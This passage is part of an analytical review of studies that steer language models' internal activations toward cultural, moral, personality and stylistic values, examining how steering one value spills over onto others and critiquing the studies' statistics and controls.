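| Hybrid 1 | 57.5% | 70.0% | 53.6% |
| Hybrid 2 | 56.7% | 70.4% | 53.0% |

With 1,000 questions, each of these figures has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Llama's small losses could be noise, but Gemma's loss of nearly eight points in Hybrid 2 is too large for that. More than half of that loss also occurs with the detailed prompt alone, so steering isn't the only cause.

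The researchers also measured perplexity, which rises when text is less predictable to a model and is a rough indicator of damaged fluency. It stayed near its normal level at α = 0.2 and rose visibly at higher strengths, so the first version capped α at 0.4. The later version exceeds that cap, using 0.45 for Qwen's close match to Vietnam and 0.54 for three of Llama's four results. Any resulting damage to the model's writing wouldn't show on the map, because the scoring uses only the letters A and B.

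### Comparing the coupling with human data

Dang and colleagues suggest that the coupling mirrors the country-level correlation of 0.474. If so, spillover is partly a sign that the models have learned a real correlation. The researchers don't calculate how much spillover this correlation would predict, but the calculation is simple.

If each axis is scaled so that countries have a standard deviation of 1, the slope of the regression line between the axes equals their correlation. A country that is one unit more secular than average will be, on average, 0.474 units more self-expressive, and the same slope applies when predicting secularity from self-expression. A model that followed this pattern would have an E of about 0.47 whichever axis the researchers steered.

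With vectors alone, all 12 measured ratios exceed 0.474, and the overall figures exceed it by at least half. In the hybrid condition, only Llama's family and legal ratios are lower. So even taken at face value, the country-level correlation is too weak to explain most of the measured spillover. It would explain even less with a different set of countries, such as the 64 societies from 1999–2001, where the correlation is about 0.09.

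The axes may be scaled differently in the experiment, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. If the spread of countries on one axis is $k$ times the spread on the other, the predicted ratios are $0.474k$ for steering along one axis and $0.474/k$ for steering along the other. For their average to reach 0.77, $k$ would have to be about 2.9, but the two axes cover similar ranges on the older coordinates.

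The product of the two ratios is a better quantity to compare, because $k$ cancels out:

$$E_H \times E_V = 0.474^2 \approx 0.22$$

If both ratios were 0.77, the product would be 0.59. Anyone with separate results for the horizontal and vertical vectors could run this test, whatever the units.

However, "mirroring human data" could also mean moving along the line on which countries differ most. When two equally scaled variables have any positive correlation, that line is at 45 degrees, so the predicted E is 1. The same survey data can therefore predict 0.47 or 1, depending on the interpretation, and the measured ratios fall mostly in between. The hypothesis needs to be more specific before these ratios can test it.

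A finer comparison would use individual questions, pairing each of the five horizontal questions with each of the five vertical ones to make 25 pairs. If models have learned the human pattern, steering the answer to one question should have the largest side effects on the questions that correlate with it most strongly among people. That result would be much less likely to occur by chance than a single diagonal movement.

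The researchers became more cautious between the two versions. In May, Dang and Masud called the entanglement a "critical validation" of the models' relationship to human data and described modernity as a "monolithic latent feature". By June, Dang and colleagues wrote only that the coupling was "not necessarily an artifact" and described the values as coupled structures. The weaker wording fits the results better. If one internal feature controlled both axes, the two vectors should move a model along the same line, with average ratios of at least 1.

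### Two missing comparisons

Neither version tests a random vector, although one could plausibly move a model on the cultural map. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering in random directions modestly improved results on three tasks, including a test of general knowledge.

A disruptive vector could even produce a diagonal shift. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.9 for the secular or self-expressive option on all ten questions. The vector makes the model less certain about everything, halving the difference between the two letters' scores on each question, so all ten probabilities fall to 0.75. The model now looks more traditional and more survival-oriented by similar amounts, and E is close to 1, although the vector contains no information about culture. In a related effect from the earlier self-driving-car experiment, merely making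 Phi-4's decisions less extreme brought them closer to those of real countries.

Dang and colleagues show that a negative α reverses the direction of movement. This rules out pure confusion, which should pull answers toward the middle with either sign. They take the reversal as evidence that the vector represents a genuine two-way axis, but an arbitrary vector could produce it too. The effect of almost any small change to an activation is roughly proportional to its size, so a random vector that happens to favour traditional answers at a small positive α will usually favour secular ones at a small negative α.

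A suitable control would add random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and with the same values of α. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses this kind of comparison in an unrelated experiment, matching the random direction's magnitude to the real one's at each position in the text. If random vectors moved the cultural models much less than the real vectors did, or moved them in many different directions, that would strengthen the case that the diagonal is related to culture.

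The researchers also don't report the cosine between the horizontal and vertical vectors. Without it, we can't tell whether the vectors already overlap or whether the later layers mix their effects. Overlap is quite likely with this method. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) argues that vectors made by averaging differences contain several concepts, and *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about ordinary steering vectors, particularly for cultural alignment. If the "secular" option in a dilemma usually also sounds more tolerant, the average difference will include tolerance, regardless of what the model knows about real societies.

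Dang and colleagues call $E = 0$ perfect orthogonality and infer from their ratios that models don't encode the two values independently, but the ratios measure only changes in answers. Abootorabi and colleagues avoid this problem in their study of Schwartz's values by measuring the geometry of the steering vectors separately from each vector's effect on other values.

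## What moving one value does to the others

Two axes are too few to show whether spillover follows a pattern. Abootorabi and colleagues used 20 of Schwartz's values, steering a model toward one at a time and measuring how its answers about the other 19 changed. If models have learned Schwartz's circle, steering toward one value should also raise compatible values and lower opposing ones.

### Comparing 20 vectors with a circle

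The researchers assembled 26,428 pairs of answers. Each pair answers one question, with one answer expressing a value and the other neutral about it. About 97% of the pairs come from an existing collection of arguments on public issues, which crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. People wrote the value-expressing answers in this collection, and a language model wrote the neutral ones. The researchers checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid. The experiments use 200 pairs per value, 90% to build the vector and 10% to test it.

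Each steering method gives one vector $v_b$ for each value $b$. Before comparing the vectors, the researchers subtracted the average of all 20:

$$\tilde v_b = v_b - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} v_j$$

Subtracting the average matters because in most pairs a person wrote one answer and a machine wrote the other. All 20 vectors probably contain some of that difference in style, which would make them look alike. The subtraction removes whatever they share. Its effect is too uniform to create a circle by itself, as is the effect of centring people's questionnaire ratings.

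The cosines between the adjusted vectors form a 20 × 20 similarity matrix. A second matrix holds the cosines that the theory predicts for two values $k$ steps apart on the circle:

$$T = \cos(18° \times k)$$

Neighbouring values such as achievement and dominance (power over people) have a predicted cosine of 0.95, and opposite values have −1. The researchers ranked the 190 different pairs of values by similarity in each matrix and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

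### Seven steering methods

Four of the seven methods take their direction from the activations:

- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the average-difference recipe that Dang and colleagues used.
- Sparse activation steering (SAS) does the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder.
- SphericalSteer rotates an activation toward the average difference without changing its length.
- ODESteer trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of activation apart, then moves an activation in small steps toward the value-expressing side.

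OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer search for a change to the activations, in any direction, that makes the value-expressing answer more likely.

The next table gives each method's correlation with the circle. The gain is how many percentage points more often the model chose the answer expressing the value the researchers were steering toward.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, correlation | Qwen3.5-9B, gain | Llama-3.1-8B, correlation | Llama-3.1-8B, gain |
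|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From activations** | | | | |
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| **From the output** | | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| **No steering** | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

On Qwen, OPT steered the target value about as well as SphericalSteer, but OPT's vectors had little relation to the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that an optimised vector only has to change the answer, so it need not match how the model represents the value.

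They describe the two groups as steering about equally well. That is roughly true for Qwen, but on Llama three of the activation-based methods gained nearly three times as much as OPT. Weak steering might therefore produce messy vectors. ODESteer is evidence against that, because its gain on Llama was as small as BiPO's, yet its correlation with the circle was 0.31.

Even in the best match, a correlation of 0.51, the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The reported significance (p < 10⁻¹³) is also overstated, because the test treats the 190 pairs as independent although each vector appears in 19 of them.

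The labels could also explain part of the match. Crowdworkers often gave an argument several values. If many arguments carry both the achievement and the power label, the two vectors come partly from the same texts and will be similar whatever the model has learned about values. When the researchers raised the share of single-label arguments to about half, the correlation on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. It also fell without steering, from 0.22 to 0.12, and stayed below 0.08 for the optimised methods. CAA and SAS therefore still matched the circle better than the optimised methods did, but a test with only single-label arguments might find a weaker match. Paraphrasing all the questions and answers made almost no difference to CAA.

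### One cell of the transfer matrix

Similar vectors need not have similar effects, so Abootorabi and colleagues measured the effects separately. For each pair of values $a$ and $b$, they steered toward $a$ and recorded the change in how often the model chose the answers expressing $b$. These changes form a 20 × 20 transfer matrix $M$ with 380 off-diagonal cells.

Some vectors have strong effects on everything, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. To isolate what is specific to a pair, the researchers removed the row and column averages:

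$$R_{ab} = M_{ab} - \text{mean of row } a - \text{mean of column } b + \text{overall mean}$$

The last term corrects for subtracting the overall mean twice.

Suppose that steering toward achievement raises the choice of dominance answers by 12 points. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The achievement vector raises other values by 5 points on average, dominance rises by 4 points on average under the other vectors, and the overall mean is 2. Then

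$$R = 12 - 5 - 4 + 2 = 5$$

The researchers multiply each result by the cosine the theory predicts, here 0.95, which gives about 4.8. The average over all 380 cells is the transfer score, which is high when a method raises neighbouring values more than expected and opposite values less than expected.

The cell for an opposite value shows a catch. Being dependable toward one's own group is ten steps from achievement. Suppose the achievement vector raises it by 3 points, while the average vector raises it by 6:

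$$R = 3 - 5 - 6 + 2 = -6$$

Multiplying by −1 gives +6, an even better score than the one for dominance, although the model has become more likely to choose the dependable answer. Abootorabi and colleagues say that good methods suppress opposing values, but after this adjustment a value can count as suppressed when it has only been raised less than usual.

The activation-based methods had clearly positive transfer scores, and the optimised methods scored near zero. A second measure ignores the size of the effects and shows only whether the adjusted transfer, averaged at each of the ten distances on the circle, falls as the distance grows. A score of 1 means it falls steadily. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 and the optimised methods between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, and the optimised methods had negative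 scores.

Each of these scores comes from only ten averages. A rank correlation of ten points has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so ODESteer's 0.33 on Qwen is not clearly better than BiPO's 0.20. Individual cells are noisier still, because each value has only 20 test questions (ten percent of 200 pairs) and one changed answer moves a cell by 5 points.

The researchers also argue that a method's match with the circle predicts its transfer score better (correlation 0.84) than its gain on the target does (0.78). But these correlations come from seven methods on two models, and 14 observations are too few to distinguish correlations that close.

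### Unpredictable spillover is still spillover

It would be a mistake to read the optimised methods' low scores as independent control. Suppose three methods all steer toward achievement:

- Method A raises the neighbouring values by 4 points and lowers the opposite ones by 4.
- Method B changes the same values by 4 points each, but up or down at random.
- Method C changes nothing except achievement.

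Method A gets a high transfer score, while B and C both get about zero. C would suit someone who wanted independent control, but B would be no better for them than A. B may be worse, because nobody could predict which values it would damage.

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the optimised methods resemble B and shift related values unpredictably. That seems likely, given how few constraints these methods place on their vectors. However, they publish only summary scores, which can't distinguish B from C. Dividing the average size of the unadjusted off-diagonal changes by the change in the target value would distinguish them, and the result could be compared directly with the entanglement ratio.

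The unadjusted matrix matters for the activation-based methods too. If all 20 vectors make the model prefer answers written by people, each will raise all 20 values. This is spillover in the ordinary sense, but subtracting the row and column averages removes this effect from the matrix completely.

### Model size, family and instruction tuning

Larger models have vectors that match the circle better, at least with CAA:

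| Family | Correlation with the circle, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8B), 0.34 (2B), 0.41 (4B), 0.46 (9B) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.13 (1B), 0.30 (4B), 0.41 (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7B), 0.31 (14B), 0.33 (32B) |

SphericalSteer follows the same trend in both Qwen families. Without steering, the match changes much less with size.

The score depends on model family as well as size. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.20 for Falcon, 0.32 for Mistral, 0.37 for Llama-3.1 and 0.46 for Qwen3.5, and take this as a sign that newer models organise values more faithfully. But in their comparison of the seven methods, they report 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B using the same method, which would put it ahead of Qwen3.5. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the trend within each family is more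 convincing than the ranking of families.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, weakened the match. On Qwen3.5-9B, CAA's correlation fell from 0.46 in the base model to 0.24 in the tuned one, and SAS's fell from 0.51 to 0.33. The comparison covers one pair of models, and the researchers don't report transfer matrices for the tuned version.

Dang and colleagues used average-difference vectors in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and at least the Llama model was instruction-tuned. If the same trends hold for their axes, human-like geometry should be fairly weak under these conditions. That is another reason to doubt that the spillover they found mainly copies the human pattern.

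### Predicting spillover from the model's own answers

Changing one value in a model could shift the others in a regular pattern that doesn't follow any theory of human values. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to learn the pattern from the models themselves. They used yes-or-no questions to score Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT on 17 "values", a loose term here because the list includes achievement, religiousness, empathy and anxiety disorder.

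The researchers changed the model's answers by giving it a role, such as an energy manager with a particular personality type, or by multiplying one sparse-autoencoder feature by 100. Combining each of 101 roles, including a blank one, with each of 25 features gave 2,525 sets of scores.

An algorithm then turned these scores into a graph. It starts with a link between every pair of values and deletes a link if the two values' scores are unrelated once other values are held constant. It also gives the remaining links a direction where it can. An arrow from resilience to achievement would be a prediction that changing resilience also changes achievement.

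Kang and colleagues tested the graph with new roles and questions. Whenever a role or feature changed one value, they counted how often the values downstream of it in the graph also changed, and how often values changed that should have stayed the same according to the graph. For comparison, they used a graph that GPT-4o had written from Schwartz's theory.

| Model and intervention | Learned graph: expected to change | Learned graph: not expected | Reference graph: expected to change | Reference graph: not expected |
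|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

In all four cases, the values that the reference graph predicted would change did so less often than the others. The learned graph was right more often than not, but its advantage was small except for features in Llama. About half of the values it predicted would stay the same changed anyway.

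Kang and colleagues conclude that models' values have a different structure from people's. The reference graph is poor evidence for that, because it contains no human data. Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible, but not which ones cause which, so GPT-4o had to make up the graph's causal arrows. Many of the 17 values also don't appear on Schwartz's circle.

The arrows may also not be causal. A role changes many values directly, so a model given the role of energy manager may score higher on both resilience and achievement without either one affecting the other. To test an arrow properly, researchers would have to change one value by itself, which nobody knows how to do.

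Their counts of affected values are more useful. Roles changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while features changed 4.3 and 4.2. This suggests that features are more selective, although a weaker intervention would also change fewer values. But when a feature changed one value, roughly half of the others changed too. That can be consistent with the low averages if a few features changed many values and the rest changed almost none.

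### Moral foundations, Schwartz values and politics

Steering a value from one theory can also shift values from another. Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It groups the last three as "binding" foundations, which hold communities together and are associated with political conservatism in surveys. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for each foundation in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

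The vectors come from about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation. The researchers added them at several strengths and gave the models a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the targeted foundation's score rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength. They chose the layer for each model using this same relationship, which will have made the result look more regular, but it is still very regular across four model families.

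Yu and colleagues then gave the steered models a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values and a single question about political views, answered on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. They report that the answers to both changed as psychologists would expect, including in the link between binding foundations and conservatism. The models kept their general ability as long as the added vector was no more than a fifth of the activation's usual length.

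They take these shifts as evidence that the model represents morality, values and politics in a shared structure. Some of the agreement may come from overlap between the questionnaires, since Schwartz's conformity and tradition are much the same as authority. Overlap is harder to use as an explanation for the political question, which doesn't mention morality. But the model could also have learned which political label usually goes with talk of loyalty and obedience, in which case the vector has changed the kind of person the model imitates.

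The result from the single Qwen pair above may not generalise to other models. The study also found that instruction tuning made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to moral steering, but made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more responsive.

### Chinese social values across languages

None of these studies shows whether a vector still works in another language. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested this with 12 values that the Chinese government promotes as core socialist values:

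- national: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony
- social: freedom, equality, justice, rule of law
- personal: patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote dilemmas based on topics from the *People's Daily*, and two annotators kept 14,400 of them. Each dilemma offers one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it. The researchers translated the set into five languages.

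They built average-difference vectors and added them only at the half of the layers where the two kinds of activation were furthest apart. In Qwen3-8B, this made the value-upholding option more likely by an average of 5.6 percentage points in Chinese, 7.3 in English, 7.9 in Russian and 9.3 in Japanese. The effect varied widely between values. Support for the rule of law rose by 29 points in Japanese, while support for freedom fell by 0.2 in Chinese.

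Vectors built only from the Chinese dilemmas also worked in five other languages. This suggests that the model uses some of the same directions for a value whatever the language of the prompt. That would help anyone steering a multilingual assistant, but would make it harder to change the assistant's values in only one language.

The vectors also had effects outside the dilemmas. On FLAMES, a Chinese safety test with open-ended answers, steering made the answers less harmful in all four categories that Xu and colleagues tested. On ValuePrism, an English dataset about competing values, steering raised accuracy for five of seven values and slightly lowered it for democracy.

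These tests measure each vector's effect on its own value or the closest equivalent. The researchers did not measure its effects on the other 11 values, and there are good reasons to expect them to be large. Many of the rejected options favour short-term or personal gain, so all 12 vectors may contain a general preference for unselfish behaviour. That preference alone could explain the improvement on FLAMES.

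The choice of opposing values could also link particular pairs of values. At the personal level, the list of opposites gives "extreme individualism" as an opposite of prosperity, civility and patriotism. It also gives a form of "freedom" combined with pleasure-seeking as an opposite of patriotism and the rule of law. Freedom is one of the 12 values, so a vector that makes a model more patriotic may make it less favourable to freedom simply because of how the researchers wrote the dilemmas.

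The existing evaluation set is enough to check this, with 2,400 dilemmas, or about 200 per value. Running all 12 vectors on every dilemma would give a transfer matrix with ten times as many questions per value as the one for Schwartz's circle.

### Should spillover look human or disappear?

Researchers disagree about what a good steering method should do to the other values. For Dang and colleagues, the ideal entanglement ratio is 0. In work on neuron-level editing, any movement in other values also counts as leakage. Abootorabi and colleagues instead want steering to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, as their theory predicts for people. Yu and colleagues also count side effects as a success when theory predicts them. Kang and colleagues accept any predictable side effects, whether or not they resemble the pattern in people.

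These goals conflict directly. Take a method that reproduces the circle perfectly, so that raising one value by 1 changes each other value by $\cos(18° \times k)$. The average size of the change in the other 19 values is

$$\frac{2(0.95 + 0.81 + 0.59 + 0.31 + 0 + 0.31 + 0.59 + 0.81 + 0.95) + 1}{19} \approx 0.61$$

A perfectly human-like method would therefore have an average entanglement ratio of 0.61, not far below the 0.72 to 0.81 that Dang and colleagues found with vectors alone. A method with no spillover would get a transfer score of zero, the same as a useless method.

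Perfect human-likeness would also restrict which combinations of values a model can reach. Adding cosine waves with the same period gives another cosine wave with that period, so any mix of the 20 vectors would produce a single peak on the circle and an equally deep trough opposite it. Someone steering the model could choose only the position and height of the peak, and those two numbers would determine the shifts in all 20 values.

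For example, it could raise achievement by 1 and hold dominance at 0, but only if the peak were a quarter of the circle from dominance, at independence of thought. Independence of thought would then rise by $1/\cos 72° \approx 3.2$, and tradition would fall by the same amount. Real steering vectors match the circle only loosely, so they can probably move values more separately than this.

The case for human-like spillover is strongest when the aim is to simulate people. Few people care intensely about achievement but are indifferent to power, so a simulated survey sample made up entirely of such people would be unrealistic. Abootorabi and colleagues add that the side effects of steering a value might be easier to foresee than those of steering a surface behaviour such as politeness, which might unexpectedly suppress honesty.

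It is hard to decide which human pattern to copy. Schwartz's circle describes how priorities vary between people, but steering is more like changing one person's mind. Because achievement and power share motives, someone who comes to value achievement more may also come to value power more, but a correlation between people doesn't establish that. The two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map offer even less guidance, because their correlation can be moderate or almost zero depending on which countries are included.

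A typical pattern is also a poor guide to an unusual request. If someone asks only that an assistant accept elective holidays, and its views on protest or trust change too, the steering has gone wrong for that person, even if most secular societies would show the same combination.

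## Why the dimensions move together

Scoring probably causes some of the spillover between cultural values, but not most of it. The rest could come from the steering vectors, from what models have learned, or from both. Researchers can build better vectors if the vectors are the cause, but this will help much less if the model has learned that secular people are usually tolerant too.

### Values that occur together in text

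Language models learn by predicting text, and people who write in favour of abortion rights often also write in favour of gay rights. A model predicts such text better if it assigns a higher probability to one opinion after seeing the other. Steering it toward support for abortion rights could therefore also increase its support for gay rights, even if the steering vector isolates the opinion on abortion.

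Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, ran a similar test on writing style. They asked models to rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, length or variety of vocabulary. They scored each attribute with a fixed formula and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The difficulty formula uses sentence length and syllables per word, while the formality formula uses the mix of parts of speech, so a writer can in principle change either score without changing the other.

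In a two-dimensional version of the test, each text is a point on a chart, with reading difficulty on the horizontal axis and formality on the vertical axis. A request to change only the difficulty should move the text horizontally. But when Llama-3.3-70B made its texts harder to read, they also became more formal, so they moved diagonally.

The researchers then compared requests that follow this pairing ("harder to read and more formal") with requests that go against it ("harder to read and less formal"). They measured error as the distance between the point the user asked for and the point the rewrite reached. The median error was 0.404 for requests that followed the pairing and 0.535 for those that went against it. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave similar results.

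Chang and colleagues also measure side effects separately. If $m$ is the movement of the text and $m_\perp$ is the part of it at right angles to the request, their measure is

$$\frac{|m_\perp|}{|m|} = \sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the requested and actual movement. For a request along one axis of a two-dimensional chart, the entanglement ratio is $\tan\theta$, so the two are easy to convert. Even the best model had a median of 0.718, which is an angle of 46 degrees and would correspond to $E \approx 1.03$. That isn't directly comparable with the cultural ratios, because these requests changed three of the four attributes at once and a model could also get the balance between them wrong. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but had nearly as many side effects.

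This doesn't prove that the training text causes the coupling. Chang and colleagues didn't count how often difficult texts are also formal, although they thought a preliminary test suggested that the coupling comes from the models. Some of it may come from English. For example, replacing "it" with "the committee" adds a noun and several syllables, which raises both formality and difficulty no matter who does the rewriting.

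They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that landed near the requested point. The training requests changed only one attribute each. Before training, side effects were 0.114 higher for requests that went against the pairing than for those that followed it, and afterwards the gap was only 0.005. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of more independent control, but the separate figures are less encouraging:

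| Type of request | Side effects before training | Side effects after training |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the usual pairing | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Goes against it | 0.330 | 0.317 |

The gap closed, almost entirely because results on the easier requests got worse. The comparison slightly favors the original model, which returned the text unchanged for 13% of the requests in the main test, because unchanged text has no side effects. The trained model came much closer to its targets overall, but this experiment doesn't show that training removed the association.

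The most direct evidence on whether the dimensions move together because of co-occurrence in training text would come from models trained on text in which the values pair up differently. Russia combines secular values with survival values, so if co-occurrence is the cause, a model trained mainly on Russian text should link secular values to self-expression values less strongly than a model trained mainly on English text, or link them to survival values instead. If the link were equally strong in both models, the co-occurrence explanation would be weaker.

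### Vectors that contain a way of answering

Secular and traditional answers can differ in more than their values. For example, the secular option may usually be more permissive or more decisive. Averaging over many dilemmas doesn't remove a difference that appears in nearly all of them. If the self-expression vector also contains that difference, steering with either vector will shift the model on both axes.

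A simple model gives an idea of how large the shared component would have to be. Suppose the part of the secular vector that really concerns secular values raises the secular score by 1 and leaves self-expression alone, while the shared part raises both scores by $m$. Then

$$E = \frac{m}{1+m}$$

For Gemma's ratio of 0.77, $m$ would have to be about 3.3, so the shared part would have to contribute more than three times as much to the intended movement as the part about secular values. Removing the shared part would then remove 77% of that movement. If it removed much less, the high ratio would need another explanation.

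Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied this kind of removal to vectors for risk-taking. They steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the effect on two questionnaires and two gambling games. They also built twelve directions for features of the task that have little to do with risk. One contrasts instructions to choose large and small numbers, and another contrasts agreeing and disagreeing with the statements in a personality questionnaire.

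Some of these directions shifted the questionnaire's risk-taking profile on their own. The direction for agreeing with the personality statements shifted it by 0.56, more than any of the risk vectors, which shifted it by 0.15 to 0.44. The directions for large quantities shifted it by 0.11 to 0.29, so steering a model toward larger numbers can look like changing its personality.

The researchers removed the twelve directions in two ways. Both use the same formula, where the $q_i$ are perpendicular directions of length one that together span the twelve:

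$$x' = x - \sum_i (x \cdot q_i)\,q_i$$

Removing the directions from the steering vectors that shifted the questionnaire results left 64–66% of their effect. Removing them from the model's activations, at every layer and every token, reduced the median effect to −0.11 times its original size, a small effect in the wrong direction. Removing twelve random directions from the activations left 99% of the effect.

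So these response features made up only a modest part of the vectors, but the vectors' effect on the answers depended almost completely on them. This resembles the earlier invented model, in which two perpendicular vectors had overlapping effects because the later layers combined them. Different values could have separate directions at the point where researchers add the vectors, but still affect answers through the same later computations.

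The collapse could also have happened because removing the twelve directions from the activations damaged the models' ability to answer questionnaires. The removal changed the answers of unsteered models too, and Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that it may have disrupted answering in general. A model needs some way to represent "agree" and "5" to fill in a questionnaire, and without it there may be nothing left to steer.

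The vectors' own loss of about 35% is easier to interpret. In the simple model above, a shared part of that size gives a ratio of 0.35, less than half of Gemma's 0.77. This comparison is rough, because nobody knows whether the shared part is as large in vectors for cultural values as in vectors for risk.

In the same study, vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers or their personalities had a clear effect in 31 of 40 tests on questionnaires but in none of 40 tests on the games. Dang and colleagues' dilemmas describe actions, but the model only picks a letter in response. The two axes might therefore move together when models answer questions about values but not when they act on those values.

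A shared way of answering would be fairly easy to test for with dilemmas that have no cultural content, such as whether an office printer should use fixed settings or let everyone choose their own. If the secular and self-expression vectors both push the model toward free choice, they contain something more general than values. If neither does, a general preference for permissive answers can't explain why the dimensions move together.

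### Directions that depend on the recipe

Even when two values are completely separate inside a model, averaging can produce vectors that overlap. Suppose the first number in an activation records openness and the second records extraversion. In the texts used to build the vectors, the two traits have a correlation of $r$, so texts that are high in openness are also somewhat high in extraversion. Subtracting the average activation of low-openness texts from that of high-openness texts gives a direction of $(1, r)$. The same recipe gives $(r, 1)$ for extraversion. The cosine between them is

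$$\frac{2r}{1+r^2}$$

which is about 0.68 when $r$ is 0.39. Linear regression, which looks for the combination of numbers that best predicts openness, gives $(1, 0)$, because the second number adds nothing to the prediction. For extraversion it gives $(0, 1)$. The cosine is now zero, although the model and the texts are the same.

Two studies of the Big Five fit this contrast well. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* computed a vector for each trait from the average difference between texts labelled high and low on that trait. The vectors for openness and extraversion had a cosine of 0.68, and neuroticism had cosines of −0.41 to −0.55 with the other four traits. Three components captured 93–96% of the variance among the five vectors in the models analysed. For five perpendicular vectors of equal length, three components would capture 60%, or 75% after subtracting the vectors' average.

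The steered text shows what this overlap can look like. When asked how to approach an essay for a test, Llama-3-8B steered toward low conscientiousness generated a reply in the voice of a student who procrastinated, complained that their brain hurt and that essays were stupid, and expected to fail. The student sounds careless, but also anxious and moody, which are signs of neuroticism.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used regression instead. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They recorded the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions in character, and for each of five traits they fitted a direction that predicted the characters' scores. The five directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. They also separated adjectives describing opposite ends of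 a trait, even though those adjectives weren't in the data used to fit the directions.

These directions were less useful for steering. In a test where the model had to pick five of ten statements about itself, one version of the extraversion vector moved it steadily from introverted to extraverted choices, while another had no reliable effect. Adding a character description to the prompt cancelled the effect at every steering strength. Steering barely changed the model's answers to open-ended questions.

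This test doesn't show that regression solved the spillover problem, because all ten statements were about extraversion and couldn't measure whether openness also moved. The right angles may also be partly a product of the fit. The researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, and ten questions on a five-point scale allow at most 41 different totals. With at most 41 points and thousands of numbers per activation, many directions fit perfectly.

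The two studies also used different models and texts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the recipe. Comparisons within a single study are more convincing. When Frising and Balcells replaced regression with the direction along which the activations varied most, the directions for different traits tended to line up. Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine recipes across four models and found that the families of recipes used to make a pair of vectors explained 60% of the variation in the cosines, while the model explained 0.6%.

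The recipe clearly affects the angles. It may not affect spillover as much, because orthogonalizing the personality vectors in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment hardly changed the side effects. In the invented example, the averaged openness vector $(1, r)$ has an entanglement ratio of exactly $r$, so producing a ratio of 0.77 this way would require texts in which the two values correlate at 0.77. Dilemmas written by a language model could have a correlation that high. People could check Dang and colleagues' texts for it by rating each option on both axes.

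A stronger test would use both recipes to build secular and self-expression vectors from the same dilemmas, adjust the vectors' strengths until both recipes produce the same movement on the intended axis, and compare the movement on the other axis. If that movement were equal, the recipe wouldn't matter much. Dang and colleagues state that the axes stay coupled when they steer with prompts alone. This suggests that the recipe isn't the whole explanation, because prompting doesn't involve an extracted direction.

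### Cultures stored as packages

A model may have learned many kinds of people, each with a religion, a view of authority and a level of trust, rather than a separate setting for each value. Pushing it toward secular answers would then make it answer like some kind of secular person, and its other answers would reflect that person's other beliefs.

If the model has learned packages, the side effect of making a profile more secular depends on which other packages are nearby. A Mexican profile might move toward Spain, while a Bulgarian one might stay among the ex-communist countries, with no gain in self-expression. If the model had learned only that secular and tolerant opinions usually go together, the side effect would be much the same wherever it started.

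The evidence described so far is only indirect. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, giving a model a role changed more values than amplifying a single internal feature. The character descriptions that cancelled the extraversion vector also fit the idea that a whole person takes priority over a single trait. But those descriptions may simply have had a much stronger influence than the vector, which Frising and Balcells had to keep weak so that the model wouldn't produce gibberish.

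Dao-Sy and colleagues' result with mismatched countries is evidence against the idea that a value profile activates a detailed national package. If it did, giving Qwen2.5-7B the wrong country's profile should have done more damage. But the test covered only decisions about car crashes, so it may have missed packages that do exist.

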